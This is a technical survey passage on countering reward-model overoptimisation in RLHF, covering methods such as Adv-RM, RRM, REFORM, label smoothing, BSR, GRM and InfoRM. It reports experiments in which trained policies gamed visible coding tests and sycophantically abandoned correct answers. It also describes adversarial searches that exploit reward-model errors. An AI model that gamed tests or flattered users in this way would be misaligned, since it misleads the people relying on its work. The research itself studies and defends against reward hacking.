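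Fisch and colleagues bring the separate reward model back, but without reinforcement learning. They train the policy so that its implicit reward matches the scores of an explicit reward model, by minimising

$$L_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

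DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected response grows, whereas this one has a finite target for every pair. To allow for errors in the reward model, they consider a set of plausible reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and look for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference model. The loss they use in practice is

$$\min_i L_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

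The divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from the usual penalty, so it grows when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model produces, rather than when the policy produces responses that the reference model would not. A simpler variant, pessimistic DPO, adds the same divergence to $L_{\text{DPO}}$. Apart from a constant, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over the reference model's responses, so pessimistic DPO is Liu and colleagues' loss with the reference model as the baseline.

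The link between the practical loss and the worst case again depends on exchanging a maximum and a minimum, which can fail with a finite set of models. For two opposite reward models, $r$ and $-r$, the most cautious policy is the reference model itself, because any departure from it loses under one of the two. The rule behind the loss instead selects a policy that is optimal for $r$ or for $-r$. In practice, the loss also uses the reward model that the policy already matches best on each batch, not the one that scores the policy lowest. Methods that subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models are more directly pessimistic, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several of them from a single formula.

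Fisch and colleagues tested their methods on TL;DR summaries, using training data deliberately biased by summary length. They used an "oracle" reward model to relabel the comparisons and later to score the policies. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. They also trained an ensemble of five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO, and the ensemble version was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO, which has the penalty but no explicit reward model, did no better than the distillation methods.

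On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons without an artificial bias, the gains were small. The ensemble version beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from a single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. Building the ensemble from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The ensemble helped only when its members had different length biases, which the researchers could arrange because they knew which bias to expect.

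## Adding adversarially found responses to the training data

A developer can correct overrated responses with ordinary training data instead of adding a penalty term to the loss. The developer pairs each overrated response with a normal response to the same prompt and labels the normal one as preferred. The developer then retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

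A label can lower a response's score further than PET's penalty does. In the earlier example, the penalty lowered the score of the uncompared response C only until it no longer exceeded A's. If C is instead labeled as losing to A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so if C never wins a comparison, training lowers its score for as long as it runs. This is useful if C is nonsense but harmful if C is good, so the method depends heavily on correct labels.

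### Searching with a second reward model

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, finds the losing responses without human annotators. It uses two reward models: the target, which the developer wants to improve, and a second model for comparison. If the target scores a response high and the second model scores it very low, the target has probably made an error. The method has four stages:

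1. Train an adversarial policy, starting from the supervised model, to write responses of this kind.
2. Keep only the responses on which the two reward models differ by an unusually large amount.
3. Pair each of these, as the loser, with a response from the supervised model that the target scores above average for that prompt.
4. Add about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search against it.

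In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives the adversarial policy the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - w\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ is the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the supervised model's responses to the prompt $x$. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it.

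Bukharin and colleagues tried weights $w$ of 8, 10 and 12. Suppose $w$ is 10 and the threshold is zero. A response with a target score of 0.5 and a second score of −3 gets a reward of 30.5, while one with scores of 2 and 1.5 gets −13. Most of the reward therefore comes from a low second score, and the target's score only has to exceed the threshold. Rewarding disagreement alone would have been less useful, because two models can both give a good response a high score and differ only in how high.

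The second-stage filter uses the same weighted difference, $r_1 - w\,r_2$. It keeps a response if the target's score exceeds $T(x)$ and the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the supervised model's responses. If the differences for the supervised model's responses were normally distributed, about one in forty would be that large.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the search with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 8-billion-parameter targets. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 92.9% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models. Without the threshold it was zero, presumably because the policy could then get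 the highest reward by writing responses that both models scored low. Optimising a policy against the target alone for three times the best number of steps produced successful attacks only 2.9% of the time.

The search also worked on three large public reward models that score well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation.

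### Longer stable training at three times the cost

To see whether retraining helped, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the new reward models. With real preference data, the policies stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-reward experiment, however, peak quality rose only slightly. A developer who could stop an ordinary run at its peak would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. It helps developers who can't tell when the peak has passed, which is common when the reward model is their only readily available measure of quality.

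Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 83.29% to 83.99%. The final policy performed best with around 1,000 added adversarial pairs and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, because the adversarial responses resemble one another. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks, and a further round brought almost no gain.

Two rounds of adding adversarial responses took 672 hours of computing on A100 GPUs in total, compared with 224 for the standard procedure. The standard procedure takes 32 hours to train a reward model and 192 to train a policy. Each added round repeats both steps, so two rounds triple the total.

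### Errors the search does not find

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the reward model is free of errors, because Adv-RM never finds an error that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models give a nonsensical response a score of 3, the adversarial reward at $w = 10$ is 3 − 30 = −27, and training steers the policy away from that response. Shared errors are likely when the preference data are biased. If annotators tend to favour answers that agree with them, two reward models trained on their choices will probably both overrate agreement.

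Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how much of this kind of exploitation remains. In one test, they counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B did so 34.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training with an ordinary reward model, and 47.6% after training with an Adv-RM reward model. In a coding task, the share of solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 36.4% with Adv-RM. Adv-RM thus prevented more than half of the increase in abandoned answers, but less than half of the increase in gamed solutions. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation follows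 directly from Adv-RM's formula.

They also retrained a reward model on responses from a different attacker, which had to get high scores while evading a detector of exploitative responses. This approach did not use a second reward model. The rates fell somewhat further, to 43.1% and 32.3%.

Even when a search finds real errors, correcting them may not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons. During training, another language model listed the habits the policy was exploiting, such as asking several questions in one reply. The researchers then built about 15,000 corrective pairs. In each pair, the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits, while the preferred reply showed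 none and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model.

The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When Baldo and colleagues trained a new policy on it, scores on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits the new policy exploited were different from the earlier ones. One round of correction, with half as many corrective pairs as original ones, therefore didn't prevent overoptimisation. The researchers didn't test whether several rounds would.

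Protection against one kind of manipulation also transfers poorly to others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests attacks that edit rejected responses until they outscore the preferred ones. Training a reward model against word swaps chosen using its own gradients cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. But swaps proposed by a separate language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although they needed more edits. Combining four kinds of adversarial training gave the broadest protection. A judge preferred policies trained with the resulting reward model to those trained with the ordinary one, by 46% to 43% under a weak KL penalty and 46% to 40% under a stronger one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

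Some methods keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the model and the policy can settle on shared errors unless outside preference data keep correcting them. The new pairs can also be used without further training. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of good and hacked responses to find directions in the reward model's internal features associated with hacking, then removes those directions from the weights that compute the final score. In tests on eight reward models, this gave better protection than fine-tuning.

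### Responses taken from other prompts

Losing responses can also come from the preference dataset itself, which takes much less computation than an adversarial search. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes responses written for one prompt and uses them as losers for another, to remove preferences that don't depend on the prompt. If 80% of winning responses in a dataset are longer than the losers, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always preferring the longer response. Length becomes less predictive of which response wins once long winning responses also appear as losers on unrelated prompts.

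For each prompt, the method takes four unrelated responses from two other comparisons chosen at random. It labels each of the prompt's own two responses as better than all four, which gives eight new comparisons, and labels the six possible pairs of unrelated responses as ties. Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new ones and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

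RewardBench scores changed more than they did with Adv-RM, but less evenly. The two experiments used different models and data, so only the changes within each are comparable.

| RewardBench category | Before Adv-RM | After Adv-RM | Before RRM | After RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21 | 96.09 | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 61.18 | 64.04 | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 85.41 | 85.14 | 78.54 | 83.90 |
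| Reasoning | 89.38 | 90.70 | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 83.29 | 83.99 | 80.61 | 84.15 |

Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the fall in reasoning may have to do with mathematics and coding, where features such as length and formatting matter less.

RRM also improved the responses that the reward model selected. With best-of-64 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The unadjusted rate rose only from 57.6% to 63.0%, while the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. Much of the length-adjusted gain came from winning about as often with far shorter answers. For policies trained with DPO, leaving out the ties made little difference, lowering the length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7%.

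Unrelated responses are easy to recognise. When Bukharin and colleagues used them as attacks on 128 prompts, none succeeded. But they also found RRM to be a strong competitor to Adv-RM in policy training, though less stable. RRM therefore probably helps by weakening the link between a response's style and its being preferred, rather than by exposing responses that the reward model badly overrates. The two methods address different errors, and a developer could use both.

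RRM's labels rest on the assumption that even the rejected response to a prompt is acceptable. This seems doubtful for the safety comparisons in the dataset. If a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and the rejected response supplies them, RRM labels that response as better than a harmless text on another subject. The rise in safety accuracy suggests that such cases did little damage overall.

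### Letting the reward model guide the search

Adv-RM and RRM only add comparisons in which an unusual response loses to an ordinary one or two unrelated responses tie. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good responses that the reward model underrates. Their method, REFORM, guides the search with the scores of the model being corrected, so it needs no second reward model.

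To find underrated responses, REFORM starts with a policy that follows the preferences in the dataset. At each step it takes the policy's five most probable next tokens and chooses the one that minimises

$$r(x, y_{\le i}) - \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{\le i}$ is the response up to and including that token. The first term favours a low reward and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign between them, which for a positive $\alpha$ would favour improbable tokens.) The reward model learned from complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only approximate. To find overrated responses, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward.

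The method keeps an underrated response only if it scores below the original loser, and labels it as better than that loser. It keeps an overrated response only if it scores above the original winner, and labels it as worse than that winner. To save compute, the method searches only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to have the most influence on training.

One published example uses a prompt about what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The search produced a long, misspelled refusal that scored −3.6, while the original losing response, which suggested cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules, scored 0.7. REFORM labels the refusal as the winner. The search also produced a response whose score was too high, a misspelled answer to a request for help stealing personal data. It scored 6.0, while the original winner scored 3.4.

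Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets with reward models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. REFORM enlarged the datasets by 10%, whereas their version of RRM made them eight times as large.

| Dataset | Original pairs | With REFORM | With RRM | Original accuracy | REFORM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

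The losses in accuracy are within the sampling error of a 512-example test. On average, making responses wordier, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting them in capitals affected the retrained reward models less than ordinary or RRM models, although capitals alone brought a slight decline. The retraining had to start from scratch, because when Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, close to chance.

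Policies trained on the corrected reward models were as readable as before and slightly less harmful. But the PPO run used early stopping, so it doesn't show whether REFORM would delay overoptimisation during long training, as Adv-RM did.

### Good answers labelled as losers

Adv-RM treats unfamiliarity together with a very low second score as evidence that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues had people check this on 50 examples per method. For attacks on the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, the annotators judged the adversarial response worse every time. For the two Nemotron models, they judged it worse in 83% and 79% of cases. The remaining cases, in which the adversarial response was tied or better, suggest that up to about a fifth of such labels may be unjustified. Language-model judges varied more. For attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed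 71% and Llama 405B only 24%, possibly because the attacks also fooled the judge.

The assumption seems reasonable when the models disagree extremely, since the second model's low score is then strongly related to poor quality, but it fails for milder disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that policies optimised too long against a reward model often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. A response may also look unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to its content. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a measure of unfamiliarity correctly flagged a wrong answer, but probably because of its formatting, so it might also have flagged a correct answer in the same format.

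How often a high-scoring response is a genuine success depends on the task. Beigi and colleagues counted 32 genuine and 74 exploitative high-scoring responses in their test of agreement with users, but 2 genuine and 303 exploitative ones in the coding task. Treating all of them as bad would mislabel almost a third of the responses in the agreement test and under 1% in the coding task. Their detector also worked less well when they trained it on all of the attacker's high-scoring responses without filtering, with a rate of gamed coding solutions of 27.9%, compared with 18.4% with the filter.

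*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) makes an even stronger form of the assumption. It trains a second network to treat every output of the current policy as a negative example and every piece in the dataset as a positive one. This may suit a task that aims to sound like the dataset, but it would be a poor fit where the policy is supposed to produce better answers than the data contain.

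Now suppose C, the unfamiliar response in the earlier example, is excellent, but 95% of the comparisons between A and C wrongly label C as the loser. The best-fitting score for C is then $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ points below A's. Training with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 1$ makes C's probability relative to A's about 19 times lower than under the reference model. Other responses with C's unusual features may also receive lower scores.

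Further rounds of Adv-RM wouldn't correct this mistake, because the search rewards the adversarial policy only for responses that the target scores above average. REFORM's search for underrated responses could find such an answer and label it as a winner. But REFORM takes its labels from the policy that wrote the response, without anyone reading it, and can make the opposite mistake of rewarding a garbled answer. Its tests with altered responses come closest to measuring whether a retrained model scores unusual text fairly. Neither those tests nor the experiments with Adv-RM and RRM measured how answers that are both unusual and better than the ordinary ones are scored.

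Some faults also can't be captured by labelling a single response. In the counselling experiment of Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The fault is the repetition across replies, which a score for a single reply can't reflect. One such reply is harmless, so a comparison that labels it the loser for beginning with "Okay" teaches the reward model something false.

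Human checks could remove many of the wrong labels. Bukharin and colleagues considered it too expensive to have annotators take part in the search, but checking roughly 1,000 finished pairs before retraining is a much smaller job. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise suggest a further round of human labelling for the responses REFORM finds.

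## Limiting the size of scores and the features behind them

The Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum on a pair that annotators always label the same way. The loss is 0.127 when the winner scores 2 points above the loser, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training can always lower it a little by widening the gap. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so nearly every pair is of this kind. Developers can keep the gap from growing too large by softening the labels, penalising the scores or constraining the internal features from which the network computes a score.

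Uniform growth in the scores does little harm. If every score doubles, best-of-N sampling picks the same response. In policy training with a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, but the developer can double $\lambda$ to compensate. Uneven growth is worse because it can change which response ranks first.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a small example. Response A has a true quality of 1, and B and C have a quality of 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap between A and B. C has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison, and if it wins, training to convergence puts its score infinitely far above A's. A policy optimised against these scores then always writes C.

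### Softer labels

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. With smoothing $\varepsilon$, the loss for a pair with gap $g$ becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

The smoothed loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the best gap is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Smoothing also shrinks the gap for pairs with mixed labels. If A beats B in 80% of comparisons, the target falls from 80% to 74%, and the best gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05.

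The cap does not depend on the amount of evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a lucky win still puts C 2.2 points above A, so C still ranks first. The cap also applies only to pairs in the data. If A beats B and B beats a fourth response, A can end up 4.4 points above the fourth. The cap does not limit the scores of responses that nobody compared.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested label smoothing as a baseline. With 400,000 training pairs, label smoothing lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 71.5% on data similar to the training set, and from 73.4% to 72.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On human judgements from MT-Bench, it made no difference to accuracy with 400,000 pairs and added 2.8 points with 40,000. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher,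 so these tests could miss a benefit from smaller gaps between scores.

Iterative data smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, softens a label more when the data contain few comparisons like it. After each pass through the data, the algorithm moves every label $y$ part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big).$$

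The scores start out equal, so the first predictions are close to 50%. The scores for a common pair move quickly and reach the right gap before the label has changed much. For a rare pair, the label moves towards 50% before the scores have separated much, so the gap stays small.

If a pair always gets the same label, the paper's equations imply that its final score gap $g$ satisfies $\sigma(-g) = \kappa g$, where $\kappa$ is the speed of the label divided by the speed of the scores. A pair whose label moves as fast as its scores stops at a gap of 0.4. The gap is 1.6 if the pair is ten times as common, and 3.4 if it is a hundred times as common. With mixed labels, however, the gap can settle only at zero, so training for too long erases preferences that the data support. Zhu and colleagues therefore ended each pass by restoring the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data.

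They also explain why developers usually train reward models for only one pass. After a single gradient step from equal scores, a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, A would have about 460 more wins than losses, B would have about 460 more losses than wins, and C's wins and losses would differ by one. C can no longer outscore A, but it scores well above B, even though B and C are equally good. Stopping early thus gives a rarely compared response a middling score, whereas a pessimistic method would give it a low one.

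In a simulation with 60 comparisons, ordinary training led to overoptimisation, but iterative data smoothing did not. A pessimistic estimate also failed, probably because a finite deduction cannot offset an unbounded score. This part of the simulation used a single random seed. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The ordinary models began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed models' loss kept falling. When the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, the gold reward declined within a few thousand steps under the ordinary model and kept rising under the smoothed one. These models were small even in early 2024, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

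### Centring the scores

A centring penalty pulls scores towards zero. The pairwise version, which Eisenstein and colleagues used to remove the arbitrary constant from each prompt's scores, adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big]$$

to the loss. It does not limit the gap in an isolated pair, because scores of 5 and −5 have the same sum as scores of 1 and −1.

The penalty can conflict with the true order when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose A and B are both good, C and D are both poor, and annotators compared only A with B and C with D. If each comparison supports a gap of one point, the penalised loss is lowest when A and C score 0.5 and B and D score −0.5. B, the second-best response, then ranks below C, the third-best. A real network is less prone to this error because it can detect features that A and B share and that C and D lack, but the penalty still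 favours the wrong order.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested the pairwise penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for text and images, trained on about 200,000 comparisons. Accuracy on several benchmarks generally fell as they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length didn't help either, and they left both techniques out of their final model. The benchmarks were poorly suited to detecting the benefit of centring, because adding a constant to both responses' scores doesn't change which is higher. The constant matters more when a developer averages the scores of several reward models or compares scores across prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the penalty delays overoptimisation.

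Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a looser version called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It penalises the average score of a whole training batch $B$:

$$L_{\text{BSR}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) + r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)^2.$$

A pair of good responses can now score above zero as long as other pairs in the batch score below zero. Averaged over random batches of 128 pairs, the size used in the experiments, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean score plus 1/128 of the variance between pairs. The pairwise penalty includes all of that variance. BSR would therefore do almost nothing to push B below C in the example with A, B, C and D.

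### Hidden-state norms as a suspected cause

Hong and colleagues designed BSR to correct a specific fault in the network. A reward model turns each response into a long vector $h$, its final hidden state, and multiplies this by a weight vector $W$ to get the score. The score therefore equals

$$r = \|W\|\cdot\|h\|\cdot\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments, the length of $W$ stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1, so the gaps between scores had to grow through the hidden states. The distance between the winner's and the loser's hidden states did increase during training, and it varied more and more from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues conclude that the growing spread of hidden-state lengths, or norms, is the main source of overoptimisation.

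The evidence for this is suggestive. BSR made the norms more consistent; with ordinary training, they were more spread out and shifted between familiar and unfamiliar data. But the norms plotted for one 3-billion-parameter model all lie between about 90 and 93. At a fixed angle, a 3% difference in norm changes a score by only 3%, so most of the variation in scores must come from the angle.

It is also unclear why BSR should reduce the spread. The paper states that BSR pushes each score back in proportion to its size, which would affect extreme scores most, but in the formula above every score in the batch gets the same push. A different penalty, half the average of $r_w^2 + r_l^2$ over pairs, would behave as the paper describes and limit the gaps directly. At a weight of 0.01, it would stop the gap for a pair with a constant label from growing beyond about 3.9.

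The experiments themselves compared five losses. A gold reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. The researchers then measured how well each reward model ranked four responses to new prompts, written by four other language models. Besides the ordinary loss and BSR, they tested three alternatives:

- a hinge loss, which stops rewarding a gap once it reaches a set size;
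- a normalised loss, which divides each gap by $\sqrt{r_w^2 + r_l^2}$;
- a boosted loss, which also pushes every winner's score up and every loser's score down separately.

The table gives the rank correlation with the gold model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Reward model | Ordinary | Hinge | Normalised | Boosted | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
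| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.611 |

BSR's advantage was at most 0.024, while the ordinary Qwen 3B model's performance fell by 0.118 between familiar and unfamiliar response writers. The boosted loss did worse than the ordinary one, as the diagnosis predicts. But the model with the strictest limit on scores did worst. Its normalised gap cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so it can never assign a preference a probability above about 80%.

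Hong and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five passes against the Qwen 3B reward models. The gold score levelled off in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under BSR. This suggests that BSR delays the plateau, but the gold score never collapsed in the ordinary run, so the test does not show whether BSR prevents severe overoptimisation.

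They also applied BSR to an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the competing responses. The worse response has the more attractive style in the benchmark's hard pairs, and the better response has it in the easy pairs.

| BSR weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (published model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
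| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy stayed the same, but the model apparently relied less on style. This may be a good trade, since RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

With a weight of 0.001, the resulting policy's answers averaged 1,337 characters, compared with 2,180 with the ordinary reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The paper's "7% increase" is relative, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points is probably within sampling error, so the evidence for shorter answers is clearer than the evidence for a higher win rate.

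Part of the effect may come from the KL penalty. Both runs used the same weight for it, but the plotted rewards span about six points under the ordinary model and about two under BSR. If BSR's scores are a third the size of the ordinary model's, the same penalty is three times as strong relative to the reward. A fair test would have adjusted the weight for each reward model.

### Keeping the language model's features

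A reward model starts as a language model that has learned features from a vast amount of text. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a new, randomly initialised layer that outputs a score. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning through this random layer distorts the useful features, which makes the model score unfamiliar responses less accurately. Freezing the features doesn't solve the problem, because the new layer alone can't learn the preferences well enough.

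Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the original output layer alongside the new one. Both layers use the same hidden states, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ requires the hidden states to remain useful for generating text. The researchers tried the DPO loss, a version of it without a reference model, and a supervised loss on the preferred responses $y_w$:

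$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The log-probability of a whole response is usually a large negative number, and in that range this loss is almost exactly $\beta$ times the ordinary supervised loss.

The idea behind GRM came from a minimax problem like the one behind RPO, and the solution to that problem also contains a DPO term and a supervised term. In the derivation, both terms apply to the policy that is optimal for the current reward. GRM replaces that policy with the retained output layer, which need not be optimal for the reward. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that GRM is pessimistic, and any benefit must come from better features.

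The accuracy gains were large on unfamiliar data. All the reward models below have 2 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Similar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM, DPO loss | 400,000 | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
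| GRM, supervised loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| GRM, DPO loss | 40,000 | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| GRM, supervised loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On the two unfamiliar tests, GRM trained with the supervised loss on 40,000 pairs did better than an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. It also matched or beat the ensemble in most comparisons, although it requires training only one model.

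These tests use unfamiliar examples from other datasets rather than responses an optimiser found by searching for the model's mistakes. To test the effect of optimisation more directly, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They report that GRM reduced overoptimisation in both best-of-N sampling and PPO, and that it remained effective when some labels were wrong.

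Later papers have cited GRM (2024) more than they have tested it. Hong and colleagues list it as related work but did not use it as a baseline. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different reward model, describes hidden-state regularisation and several other methods as often complex and hard to apply. That description seems harsh for the supervised version of GRM, which adds one loss term and reuses a layer that the language model already has.

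### Squeezing out irrelevant information

Whereas GRM preserves features, *InfoRM* (2024) discards those that don't help to predict preferences. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses the prompt and response into a code $Z$, and a small second network computes the reward from the code alone. This is an information bottleneck, which in its general form maximises

$$I(Z;\text{preference}) - \beta\, I(Z;\text{text}),$$

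where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A larger $\beta$ forces the network to keep less information about the text.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so the standard approach replaces it with a simpler bound. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each component of the code, and the code is a random draw from those distributions. For each response, the loss then includes

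$$\beta\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \log s_j^2\big).$$

A component that always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is pure noise and adds no penalty. One that separates two kinds of response, with means of 2 and −2, adds a penalty of $2\beta$ per response. Training keeps it only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than this penalty.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which extends the method, found that responses GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were much farther from the supervised model's responses in the compressed space than normal responses were. A developer could therefore use distance in that space as a warning sign of reward hacking.

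The bottleneck shares the weaknesses of the training data because it removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels. When longer responses usually win in that data, a strong bottleneck may keep length and discard subtler signs of quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

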